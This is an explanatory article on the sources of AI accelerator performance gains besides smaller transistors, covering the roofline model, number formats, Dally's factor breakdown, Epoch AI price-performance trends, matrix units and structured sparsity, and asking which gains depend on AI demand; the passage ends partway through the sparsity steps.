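# Where AI chip performance gains come from besides smaller transistors, and which depend on AI demand

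## What AI chip performance means and how it is measured

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs the matrix arithmetic of neural networks at high speed. The two best-known families are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which descend from chips for drawing video-game images, and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own data centres. Companies use accelerators for training, which means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model (its weights) to improve its outputs, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests.

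Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For decades, such gains came mainly from smaller transistors. Engineers now also get them by rearranging the circuits, storing numbers in fewer bits, bringing memory closer to the processor and joining chips with faster links. AI companies paid for some of that work and other customers paid for the rest, so it is unclear how much of the progress would continue if AI spending fell.

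### What an accelerator does

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of repeatedly multiplying an input by a weight and adding the product to a running total. Engineers call each such step a multiply-accumulate and count it as two operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an operation on numbers in the format computers usually use for fractions, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A matrix multiplication produces a large table of running totals. No total depends on another, so thousands of circuits can work on them at once.

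*How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (Verhelst, Benini and Verma, 2025) describes a layout that almost all accelerators share. A regular array of processing elements does the multiplying. Small, fast memories on the chip feed the array, and a larger, slower memory off the chip holds whatever does not fit. Eyeriss, a 2016 research chip, had 168 multiply-accumulate units, while chips from Samsung and Tesla in 2019 and 2020 had about 10,000.

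Moving data can use more energy than the arithmetic. In one worked example, Verhelst and colleagues assume that an operation takes 0.5 picojoules and that fetching one byte from the outermost memory takes 100 picojoules. The chip would then have to perform 200 operations with each byte it fetches for the arithmetic to use as much energy as the fetching.

The largest models need more memory than one chip has, so operators spread them over many accelerators, which must then exchange intermediate results. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can send and receive 900 gigabytes per second over Nvidia's own links, about seven times the rate of the standard connection inside servers. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) uses "scale-up" for making a single computing node more powerful, including by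 linking several chips inside it, and "scale-out" for joining very many nodes into a cluster.

### Why smaller transistors bring less than they did

A transistor is an electrical switch, and an H100 contains about 80 billion of them. Manufacturers name each generation of their production methods, called a process node, after a length such as 5 nanometres. That length once matched a dimension of the transistor, but it no longer measures any one feature and is now more like a version number.

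Until the mid-2000s, each new node made chips denser and faster without making them hotter. This was due to Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard of IBM described with colleagues in 1974. If engineers reduce every dimension and the supply voltage by a factor *k*, each transistor takes up 1/*k*² of its old area and can switch *k* times as often. Its switching power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it changes by (1/*k*) × (1/*k*²) × *k* = 1/*k*². Power per transistor falls as much as area does, so a chip of the same size gives off the same heat. With *k* = 1.4, a new node gave twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, for the same power.

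The voltage could not keep falling because, below a certain level, a transistor no longer switches off cleanly and leaks current. If the voltage stays constant, power per transistor changes by a factor of (1/*k*) × 1 × *k* = 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and twice as many fit in the same area, so that area uses twice the power. Designers responded by holding clock speeds roughly steady and using the extra transistors for more parallel circuits.

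Epoch AI found no significant change in clock speed among AI accelerators released between 2010 and 2023. Chip area grew only slightly before reaching 858 square millimetres, the most that lithography machines can print in one exposure. Transistor counts doubled every 2.9 years, while peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years, so transistor counts alone do not explain the gain in speed. Smaller transistors still help because each needs somewhat less energy and more of them fit on a chip, but designers now have to find a use for the extra ones.

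### The roofline rule

More multipliers are useful only if data reaches them in time. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put this into a rule that chip designers still use:

attainable rate = the lesser of (peak throughput) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Peak throughput is the highest operation rate on the specification sheet. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the main memory can deliver. Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic done with each byte fetched, and it depends mainly on the program. On a graph of maximum achievable throughput against operations per byte, the line slopes upward and then becomes flat, like a roof. The corner marks the fewest operations per byte at which a program can reach the chip's peak.

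An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second by Epoch AI's figures, and its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The chip must therefore perform about 296 operations per byte fetched to reach its peak speed. A language model with 35 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits in the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip fetches every weight once and performs one multiplication and one addition with it, which works out to one operation per byte. At that ratio, memory limits the chip to 3.35 trillion operations per second, about a third of one percent of its peak.

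Fetching from memory takes 21 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds, so a chip with twice the multipliers and the same memory would be no faster. Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but memory that delivers 4.8 trillion bytes per second, would take 15 milliseconds per token.

Operators can get around this limit by serving many users at once. If 300 users are waiting for their next token, each fetched weight serves all 300, which is just enough for the chip to compute at its full rate. This calculation leaves out the stored text of each user's conversation, which the chip must fetch separately for each user. Training processes thousands of tokens together, so it tends to be limited by computing speed rather than memory bandwidth. Storing each weight in fewer bits also helps, because each byte fetched then carries more weights.

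Williams and colleagues illustrated the rule with two AMD server processors of the time. The newer Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak rate of the Opteron X2 but the same memory bandwidth, so a program with one operation per byte or fewer would run no faster on it. Epoch AI found a similar trend in AI accelerators, whose memory bandwidth doubled only about every four years, much more slowly than their arithmetic speed.

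The rule gives an upper bound on performance, and real programs fall below it when multipliers or memory channels sit idle. Because the rule covers only time, Verhelst and colleagues add a second version for energy. It sums the energy used for arithmetic and for fetching data, since fetching data during arithmetic takes no extra time but still uses energy. A chip can therefore be limited by its arithmetic speed and still use most of its energy on memory.

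### One chip, several scores

A chip's peak rate depends on the number format, which is the way the chip stores a number in bits. According to Epoch AI, an H100 can perform about 7, 15 or 30 times as many operations per second in 19-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit formats, respectively, as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. This is partly because the ordinary format cannot use the chip's matrix units, the circuits that multiply small matrices with one instruction. Nvidia also publishes a "sparse" rate, which includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. For the H100, it is twice the "dense" rate, which includes only operations the chip performs. The H100's sparse 8-bit rate is therefore about 60 times its dense 32-bit rate. The share of the peak rate that a real workload achieves, called its utilization, varies widely.

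Analysts then express this rate per chip or per watt. According to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, 16-bit performance per chip has grown by 36% a year. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman calculated that performance per watt has grown by 40% a year for the leading chips. An older Epoch AI post estimated that raw operations grew by only about 20% a year, excluding gains from matrix units and shorter number formats. These series cover different chips and years, so the difference between two growth rates does not measure the effect of any one cause.

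Price-performance is operations per second divided by purchase price, and it needs the most care. To calculate its figure of 49% growth a year, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's peak rate by the number of bits in the number format before dividing by the price. A chip that runs twice as fast by using numbers half as long therefore gets the same score as before. This leaves out a benefit for many buyers, since a model that works in 8 bits runs faster on hardware with an 8-bit mode. The 49% figure is also a weak guide to any single year, because the period contains only one large change of chip generation. Price-performance rose by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

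Comparisons of performance per dollar also depend on which price is used. On the same scale, where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, Nvidia's GB300 (a Blackwell chip from 2025) scores 2.33 and Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88. But Epoch AI priced the TPU at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and the GB300 at what customers pay Nvidia, which includes Nvidia's profit. Some of the gap therefore reflects that profit, and it would be smaller for an outside buyer of TPUs. The prices also cover only the chip's card or module, not the server or electricity.

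Other published series use different number formats. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts peak 32-bit rates, although AI chips now do most of their work in other formats. The choice of format can reverse a ranking. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, an AMD gaming card, the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, gave the most 32-bit operations per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better in a 4-bit format.

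A peak rate in any format can mislead for inference, as the roofline example suggests. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI agent works with about 262,000 tokens of stored text and adds about 1,000 new tokens per request. By this index, one GB300 is worth eight H200s, according to the Russian trade site ixbt.com (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). NVIDIA says its GB300 systems run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200.

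The GB300 is about 2.3, 8 or 20 times better than the previous generation, depending on the measure. The 2.3-fold gain is per dollar and ignores memory. The 8-fold gain is a modeled estimate per chip. In a test with the language model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the throughput that the index predicted, though an H200 may also fall short of its prediction. The 20-fold gain is a vendor's best case per unit of power, for a system of 72 linked chips. None of these figures is wrong, but a claim that "chips got eight times better" is hard to use without knowing the workload and whether the gain is per dollar, per chip or per unit of power.

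The choice of measure also affects estimates of total computing power for a country or the world. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit peak capacity grew 2.6-fold. IFP, a policy institute in Washington, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling to China, the United States would have 21 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026 using the 8-bit rate of Blackwell chips, or 49 times as much using their 4-bit rate.

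### The argument about AI demand

If the gains came from somewhere other than smaller transistors, it matters who paid for them. One argument runs:

1. Most of the gains in price-performance came from chip design rather than from better manufacturing processes.
2. Engineers aimed that design work at AI.
3. The work would stop if AI companies stopped buying chips.
4. Price-performance would therefore improve more slowly.

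Some sources support ranking design first among the causes of performance gains. Verhelst and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement in accelerators to five techniques: more parallel circuits, reuse of data already on the chip, shorter number formats, skipping zeros, and computing in or near the memory. Liang likewise argues that general-purpose processors and Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, once drove progress and that AI now needs specialised chips. However, the effects of design are hard to separate from those of the manufacturing process. Putting ten thousand multipliers on a chip is a design decision, but smaller transistors make room for them. Rahman attributes the growth in speed per chip to both design and process.

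The later steps of the argument are less certain. Engineers may have developed a technique for games or telephone networks before any AI company wanted it, and customers in those markets may still pay for the next version. Past improvements remain when spending stops, so the argument applies only to the rate of future improvement. Sellers with large profit margins can also cut prices when orders fall, so a dollar might buy more computing for a while even without new designs.

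The argument may hold for some components and not others, and four questions help to decide. The first is whom engineers originally built the component for. If it was not AI companies, the technology had another source of money at least once. The second is who buys it now, since a part first made for games may have come to depend on AI orders. The third is how much further it can improve. Some gains can only be repeated a few times. For example, a chip can go from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and then to 4-bit, but it cannot halve the length many more times. A gain that was about to run out would slow with or without AI money. The fourth is what remains usable if spending stops. Finished designs, factories and software do, but a half-developed product may lose its funding.

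The answer to that last question depends on how AI demand falls. In the milder case, companies stop training the largest and most capable new models but keep buying chips to run the models they have (inference). Chip designers would keep their customers, who would care even more about memory and links. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If so, inference could absorb much of the hardware that training no longer needed.

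In the severe case, AI chip purchases would collapse for both training and inference. Suppliers would then have to find other buyers for their memory, packaging and optical parts, or cut back on developing new ones.

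## How the gains since 2012 divide between causes

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published a breakdown of the gains by cause. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares two Nvidia data-centre GPUs, the K20X of 2012 and the H100 of 2022. Peak throughput rose roughly 1,000 times in those ten years, from about 4 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the B200, a Blackwell chip with a peak of 20,000 trillion, about 5,000 times that of the K20X. In both comparisons, peak throughput doubled about once a year. Nvidia calls this pace Huang's law, after its chief executive. *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post by Merritt on Nvidia's blog, contrasts it with the previous era, when engineers relied mainly on smaller and faster transistors.

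Dally gives each cause a factor, and the factors multiply to the total:

| Cause | What changed | Factor, K20X to H100 | Share | Factor, K20X to B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32 bits to 8 bits, then to 4 | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | One instruction starts many multiplications | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Process node | 28 nm to 5 nm, then to 4 nm | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
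| Sparsity | The chip skips half of the multiplications | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Die area | Two pieces of silicon (dies) instead of one | – | – | 2 | 8% |
| Product | | 1,000 | 100% | 4,800 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A tenfold gain counts as one third of a thousandfold gain, because three tenfold gains multiply to 1,000. Process contributed a 2.5-fold gain, so its share is log 2.5 ÷ log 1,000, or about 13%.

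That percentage can understate how much process matters. Without the factor of 2.5 from process, the H100 would be 400 times as fast as the K20X instead of 1,000 times.

### Weaknesses in the accounting

Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them, so a breakdown that gives more credit to design than to manufacturing makes Nvidia look good. Anyone can check the peak rates, but Dally estimated each factor's share himself.

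The totals also compare different kinds of operation, since the K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers. The B200 figure is also a sparse rate, which assumes the chip can skip certain zeros in the model. A model without suitable zeros gains at most 2,500 times. For a model that also needs 16-bit numbers, Epoch AI lists the B200 at 2,200 trillion operations per second, about 560 times the K20X's 32-bit rate.

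The process factor depends on how one measures process. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) said he used performance per watt. He found a threefold gain, which is close to the actual change in the spacing of the chip's metal wires and well below the gain of about 7 (28 ÷ 4) implied by the node names. Performance per watt leaves out how many transistors fit on a chip. According to estimates in *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, moving a circuit from 16 nm to 5 nm cuts its power to a third but its area to less than a fifth. Designers can fill the freed area with more multipliers, but a measure based on watts doesn't attribute the resulting gain to process.

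The energy figures also conflict. Four of Dally's factors (formats, instructions, process and sparsity) are supposed to reduce the energy per operation, and their product is 2,400. A second die should leave efficiency unchanged, because it doubles both speed and power. Yet the same slides put the efficiency gain at 1,250 times.

If speed rose 5,000 times and efficiency 1,250 times, power must have risen fourfold. The second die accounts for a doubling, so each die must also use about twice as much power as the K20X did. Dally's list has no factor for this extra power per die, so the product of his four efficiency factors is about twice as large as it should be. Lowering either the number-format factor from 32 to about 17 or the process factor from 3 to about 1.6 would remove the whole error.

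### A second split of the same gain

Dally's factor for number formats is based on the energy of multiplication, which grows with the square of the number of bits. Halving the length of the numbers cuts that energy to a quarter, so going from 32 bits to 8 gives a factor of 4 × 4 = 16. But the energy for moving a number falls only in proportion to its length, and chips do not become four times faster with each halving, as on the H100, where going from 16 bits to 8 only doubles the peak rate. Dally's second list also counts the step from 8 bits to 4 as a doubling, so it mixes fourfold and twofold gains per halving.

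Epoch AI's data make it possible to split the thousandfold gain by speed instead of energy:

1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 is 17 times as fast as the K20X (67 trillion operations per second against 3.9 trillion).
2. The H100's matrix units, working in a 19-bit format, are 7.4 times as fast as its ordinary 32-bit circuits.
3. Going from that format to 8 bits makes the matrix units 4 times as fast.
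4. Sparsity doubles the rate again.

These factors also multiply to about 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, number formats now account for 20% of the gain instead of 40%, matrix units for 29% and sparsity for 10%. The remaining 41% is the improvement in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That improvement combines better transistors, larger chips, higher power and more parallel circuits, so the direct effect of the manufacturing process is at most 41% in this split.

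The choice of split changes how much of the gain appears to depend on AI demand. Dally said that Nvidia designed the K20X's generation for graphics and scientific computing, and that graphics needed 32-bit numbers. Customers in those markets had their own reasons to pay for faster 32-bit arithmetic, but less reason to pay for 8-bit matrix units. AI-specific features therefore account for about three fifths of the gain in peak rate under the second split, compared with almost nine tenths if everything except process in Dally's first list is counted as AI-specific.

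### Why there is no single correct split

Some of the causes change each other's effects, so more careful measurement would not settle which split is right. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a chip uses 30 units of energy to fetch and decode an instruction. A 32-bit multiplication takes another 4 units, and a 16-bit multiplication takes 1. A matrix instruction performs 60 multiplications, so the energy to fetch and decode it falls to half a unit per multiplication.

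| Order of changes | Energy per multiplication | Gain from shorter numbers | Gain from matrix instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers first | 34 → 31 → 1.5 | 1.1 times | 20.7 times |
| Matrix instruction first | 34 → 4.5 → 1.5 | 3 times | 7.6 times |

The total gain is about 23 times in either order. But the share of the credit for shorter numbers is 3% if they come first and 35% if they come second, because they save little while the fixed overhead dominates. Averaging the two orders gives 19%, which is a reasonable way to divide the credit but doesn't measure a physical property of the chip.

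Process and design interact in the same way. One could estimate the contribution of process by asking how much faster a K20X would be if TSMC made it at 5 nm, or how much slower an H100 would be at 28 nm. The two estimates need not agree, because the first counts only the speedup of an old design, while the second also counts the performance lost from matrix units that would no longer fit.

For questions about the future, it is usually more useful to ask what would happen if one source of improvement stopped, which does not require dividing the past gain into shares that add up to 100%.

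### Growth at a fixed number format

Epoch AI avoids part of the problem by following one number format over time. It estimates that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year, which is a factor of about 22 over ten years, and it found a similar trend for 32-bit performance. Matrix units and shorter formats added further gains. In its 2023 report, Epoch AI estimated that going from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units made a chip about ten times as fast. Multiplying 22 by 10, then by 2 for 8-bit numbers and 2 for sparsity, gives almost 900, which is close to Dally's total.

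A tenfold gain takes nearly eight years at the usual pace of growth. Buyers who changed number formats got that gain in one step, but they can do so only once. The estimate rests on limited data. Across the accelerators that Epoch AI compared, the average gain over a chip's own 32-bit rate was about 5 times in the 19-bit format, 8 times at 16 bits, 13 times at 8 bits and 18 times at 4 bits.

Besides fewer bits, Epoch AI credits the matrix instructions themselves, data compression in hardware and the removal of unnecessary data buffers, all of which leave room for more operations in the same chip area. The H100's designers probably also optimised it for the shorter formats, which would make its 32-bit rate a weak baseline.

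### What buyers got per dollar

Dally's account contains no prices. To find out what buyers got for their money, Epoch AI combined prices and sales estimates for 24 accelerators and calculated, for each quarter:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Performance per dollar, measured with the bit-weighted peak rate described earlier, rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar at the start of 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025, in constant dollars. The fitted trend is 49% growth a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a lower rate, about 40% a year, because the first quarter lies above the fitted line.

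It is not clear that progress has sped up. In its 2023 report, Epoch AI found that 32-bit performance per dollar for AI GPUs doubled every 2.1 years, growing about 39% a year. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

Some of the recent growth in performance per dollar also comes from price changes rather than better chips. Epoch AI assumed that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, the same chip gave 25% more performance per dollar. Changes in Nvidia's profit margin also affect the measured growth.

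According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016, but costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars. Performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times higher, an increase of a little under 50% a year. On a logarithmic scale, the higher price offsets about a third of the gain in performance.

Dally's chart shows a much larger gain over almost the same period, about 940 times from the P100 to the B200. Leaving out operations skipped because they involve zeros halves that figure. Weighting by bits divides it by another four, to about 120 times, since the P100's rate is for 16-bit numbers and the B200's is for 4-bit numbers.

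Epoch AI's figure of 200 times is higher partly because the GB300 is a newer chip. However, Epoch AI's hardware table puts the GB300's generation at only 120 to 130 times the P100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The difference is probably because the GB300 runs more than four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16 bits. If so, weighting by bits does not remove all the benefit of shorter formats, and the 49% trend includes some of it.

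### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, developed a way to separate transistors from design that does not depend on a vendor's factors. The two Princeton researchers collected data sheets for 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 GPUs. From these they built a model that predicts a chip's performance from its physical properties alone: the process node, the die area or transistor count, the clock speed and the power limit. They then calculated:

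specialization return = measured gain ÷ gain predicted from physical properties

A return of 2 means designers got twice as much out of the same physical resources. The model predicts that an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nm could do about 1,000 times as much work as a small 45 nm chip, but only about 300 times as much if it has to stay within 800 watts.

Performance per unit area rose 510 times in custom chips that mine Bitcoin. Physical improvements account for a factor of 307 and design for a factor of only about 1.7. The best video-decoding chips were up to 64 times as fast as the oldest one, but their specialization return, the factor due to design, was below 1, so they used their transistors slightly less well than the oldest chip did. Frame rates in video games improved 13 to 16 times across several generations of GPUs, with a specialization return of 1.0 to 1.6.

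Neural networks were the exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied image-recognition networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and found that the return improved by up to six times within a few years. However, the fastest designs owed their last gains to using more of the chip.

Physical improvements make up 92% of the Bitcoin gain on a logarithmic scale, compared with 13% for process in Dally's account. The difference is partly one of definition, because Fuchs and Wentzlaff count chip area, clock speed and power as physical. The comparisons also start at different points. Bitcoin miners got most of their design gain by moving from general-purpose hardware to custom chips, and the Bitcoin comparison leaves out that gain because it covers only custom chips. Dally's comparison starts with the K20X, which had no circuits made for neural networks, so it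 includes the whole gain from adding them.

The "wall" in the title is a prediction that design improvements will run out soon after transistor improvements do, because there are only so many good ways to arrange a given computation on a fixed number of transistors. In a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff stressed that a designer cannot benefit from the same optimisation twice. They noted that returns were still rising in deep learning, though in their paper they expected these to level off too as the field matured.

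Dally's two lists give some support to this. Dividing the second by the first splits the fivefold step from the H100 to the B200 into factors of 2 from number formats, 1.2 from process and 2 from the second die. Complex instructions and sparsity, which gave a factor of 25 in the first list, added nothing more. Nvidia still found another gain in number formats after 2019, so the wall was further off than a pessimist might have thought. But nearly half of the latest step, on a logarithmic scale, came from using twice as much silicon.

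*Defying Moore* partly answers Fuchs and Wentzlaff, who looked mostly at programs that can use every additional transistor. It starts from the fact that AI programs often wait for memory. Its model divides a program's running time into parts limited by arithmetic, memory bandwidth and delays, and applies a separate speedup to each.

A typical language model spends an estimated 64% of its running time on arithmetic, 26% on memory bandwidth and 10% on delays. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes the arithmetic up to 14.5 times as fast but doesn't increase memory bandwidth. The whole program runs at most 2.9 times as fast, whereas three process generations would traditionally make it eight times as fast. Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm makes the program only 1.45 times as fast.

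The researchers tested the model on two older Nvidia chips, the V100 and its successor, the A100. Its predicted speed-up for BERT, an early language model, was 2.3 times, and the measured speed-up was 2.1. Its prediction for a recommendation model was less accurate, at 1.8 times compared with a measured 1.2. The researchers also argue that a specialised 12 nm chip could outperform the A100 and the H100, which TSMC makes at 7 nm and 5 nm. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of existing chips because the 12 nm chip is only a proposed design.

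The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Better transistors have driven most of the progress in mature types of chips, but they speed up an AI program only to the extent that memory can supply data fast enough.

### Why memory and packaging are missing from the list

Dally's factors explain a peak rate, which is calculated as if data always arrived in time. Memory therefore cannot be one of the factors, however much it affects real programs.

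Epoch AI's trend of a doubling every four years implies that memory bandwidth rose about eightfold between 2012 and 2024, while Dally's peak rate rose 5,000-fold. Shorter number formats make up some of the difference. A 4-bit number takes up an eighth of the space of a 32-bit number, so on that trend memory delivered about 64 times as many numbers per second. A program's speedup would therefore range from about 64-fold if it always waits for memory to 5,000-fold if it never does.

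The latest step, from the H100 to the B200, was more balanced between computation and memory. Dally gives the B200 a memory bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second, about 2.4 times that of the H100 version in his earlier talk. If a model's weights also shrink from 8 bits each to 4, the B200 can read them 4.7 times as fast, which almost matches the fivefold rise in peak throughput.

Memory also changes how much every other improvement helps. In *Defying Moore*'s formula, doubling memory bandwidth alone makes the language model run 1.15 times as fast. Switching to 3 nm transistors alone makes it run 2.9 times as fast, and doing both makes it run 4.7 times as fast. Multiplying the separate gains would give only 3.4 times, so a list of fixed factors can't account for the full speedup.

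Dally's list partly covers packaging under another name. Advanced packaging joins several dies and stacks of memory chips into one component. In the B200, it places the memory stacks, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), next to the processor. It also connects the B200's two processor dies at 10 trillion bytes per second, more than five times the rate of the links between separate B200s, so software can treat the two dies as one GPU.

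Dally counts this as a doubling of die area, and in his 2026 talk he admitted that Nvidia had "cheated a little bit" by calling two dies one GPU. The doubling raises performance per chip, but the buyer also pays for twice as much silicon. Performance per dollar improves only if a joined pair works better or costs less than two separate chips.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs? (2026)* measures computing performance, memory size, memory bandwidth, power and price as separate trends. These trends show when one part of the chip improves more slowly than another, but not how much each cause contributed to the gains.

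The share of a chip's peak performance that a program can use matters about as much as some of Dally's factors. Epoch AI cites a range of 20% to 70% for AI training. Going from 20% to 70% would make training 3.5 times as fast, a larger gain than Dally attributes to improvements in the manufacturing process over twelve years.

Faster chips also explain only part of the growth in training computation. Dally estimates that training a leading model took 10 million times as much computation in 2024 as in 2012. Each GPU became 5,000 times as fast, and he attributes the remaining factor of 2,000 to running many GPUs in parallel. Running them in parallel depends on links between chips and on software to divide the work, and his list includes neither.

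## Matrix units and structured sparsity

Dally credits complex instructions with a 12.5-fold gain and sparsity with a further doubling. Both save the chip work that doesn't affect the answer.

### One instruction for many multiplications

Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers from small memories near the arithmetic circuits. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally said these steps take about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a GPU. A 16-bit multiply-accumulate takes only 1.5 picojoules, so almost all the energy goes into preparation. On a general-purpose processor, he said, preparation takes about 100 times as much energy, partly because the processor predicts which instructions come next and discards work when the prediction is wrong.

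Nvidia reduced this overhead by making each instruction do more. A dot-product instruction performs four multiply-accumulates. The V100 of 2017 added an instruction that multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Nvidia calls the circuit that does this a tensor core. Each of the 32 numbers in the two multiplied matrices is used in four multiplications, so the chip also fetches fewer numbers per multiplication.

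Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, listed the energy of each instruction and its overhead as a percentage. The last two columns below recalculate that overhead from his energies:

| Instruction | Arithmetic energy | Overhead as listed | 30 pJ ÷ arithmetic | 30 pJ ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-accumulate | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% | 2,000% | 95% |
| Four-term dot product | 6 pJ | 500% | 500% | 83% |
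| 16-bit matrix instruction | 110 pJ | 22% | 27% | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | 160 pJ | 16% | 19% | 16% |

Dally's list appears to mix two measures. His first two percentages compare overhead with arithmetic, while the last two are close to overhead as a share of total energy. Overhead fell from 95% to 16% of the total.

The energy per multiply-accumulate fell from 31.5 picojoules for the single instruction to 9 for the dot product and 2.2 for the 16-bit matrix instruction. That is a 14-fold gain, close to the 12.5-fold gain that Dally credits to complex instructions. However, the gain depends on using short numbers. Based on the energies on another of his slides, a 32-bit multiply-accumulate takes 4.6 picojoules, or 34.6 with overhead. Removing all the overhead from 32-bit arithmetic, which the K20X used, would therefore reduce the energy by at most a factor of 7.5. These energies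 are for an old 45 nm process, so the ratios matter more than the absolute values.

Matrix units account for most of the increase in 16-bit speed from the P100 to its successor, the V100, and better transistors for very little. TSMC made both chips at about the same process node, and both use 300 watts. By Dally's figures, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic became 1.4 times as fast, from 10.6 to 15 trillion operations per second, while the 16-bit rate rose almost sixfold, from 21.3 to 125 trillion.

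Nvidia can't repeat that jump, which came from spreading the energy used by each instruction over more arithmetic. Dally said that instruction overhead on the GPUs Nvidia now ships is about 11%. If that is a share of total energy, removing all of it would improve efficiency by about 12% (1 ÷ 0.89). If it is a percentage of the arithmetic energy, the gain would be 11%.

Nvidia is still enlarging its matrix units. According to the company, those in Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, do twice as much work per clock cycle because they add twice as many terms to each running total at once. A matrix multiplication that takes four passes on Blackwell therefore takes two on Rubin. If overhead is 11% of total energy use, halving the number of instructions would save about 5% of the energy. The rest of the improvement comes from performing more multiplications at once, which requires more circuits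 and power.

### Google's systolic array

Google's TPUs also use matrix units, but with a much larger grid of multipliers, so each fetch supports more calculations. The first TPU, which Google began using in 2015, had 65,536 multipliers in a 256-by-256 grid. Engineers call this layout a systolic array, after the regular pumping of the heart, because data moves one step across the grid each clock cycle.

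Each cell in the grid holds one weight. Inputs enter at the left edge and move right, while running totals move down. Suppose one column holds the weights 2, 3 and 4, and its inputs are 5, 6 and 7. The top cell calculates 5 × 2 and passes 10 down. The second cell adds 6 × 3 and passes on 28, and the third adds 7 × 4, so 56 comes out at the bottom. Each input then moves right to the next column, where another cell multiplies it by a different weight.

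The cells need no instructions of their own, and they pass intermediate totals to their neighbours instead of writing them to memory. The first TPU used each input in up to 256 multiplications per fetch, compared with four for the V100's matrix instruction.

A large array is harder to use fully. A 64 by 64 block of weights fills only a sixteenth of a 256 by 256 array. Data also takes about 500 clock cycles to travel between opposite corners of the array, although a long stream of inputs hides most of that delay. A GPU divides the work among many smaller units, 896 of them in Rubin, inside programmable processors that can also handle the steps between matrix multiplications. This makes new kinds of models easier to run, but the chip uses more area and energy for control.

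Because overhead is down to about 11%, a GPU has less to gain from copying the TPU's layout than it did in 2016. Dally argued that whatever works in a specialised accelerator eventually becomes part of the GPU, and the matrix unit fits that pattern.

### Skipping two weights in every four

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and removing them, which engineers call pruning, often changes the outputs very little. A chip could in principle skip every multiplication by a removed weight, but Dally wrote that it is "surprisingly difficult" to save energy this way. If the zeros fall at random, the chip has to find the remaining weights and match each with its input, and some circuits finish before others. Dally said that EIE and SCNN, two research chips that skipped irregular zeros, gave only marginal gains once he counted the whole system.

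Nvidia's A100 of 2020 avoided this problem by requiring a fixed pattern of two zeros in every group of four weights, which engineers call 2:4 structured sparsity. It works as follows:

1. Software divides the weights of a trained network into groups of four.
2. In each group, it keeps the two weights furthest from zero and sets the others to zero.
3. It trains the network again so that the remaining weights make up for the missing ones.
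4. It stores the two remaining weights, each with a two-bit label that gives its position in the group.
5. The matrix unit reads the labels, selects the two matching inputs and performs two multiplications instead of four.

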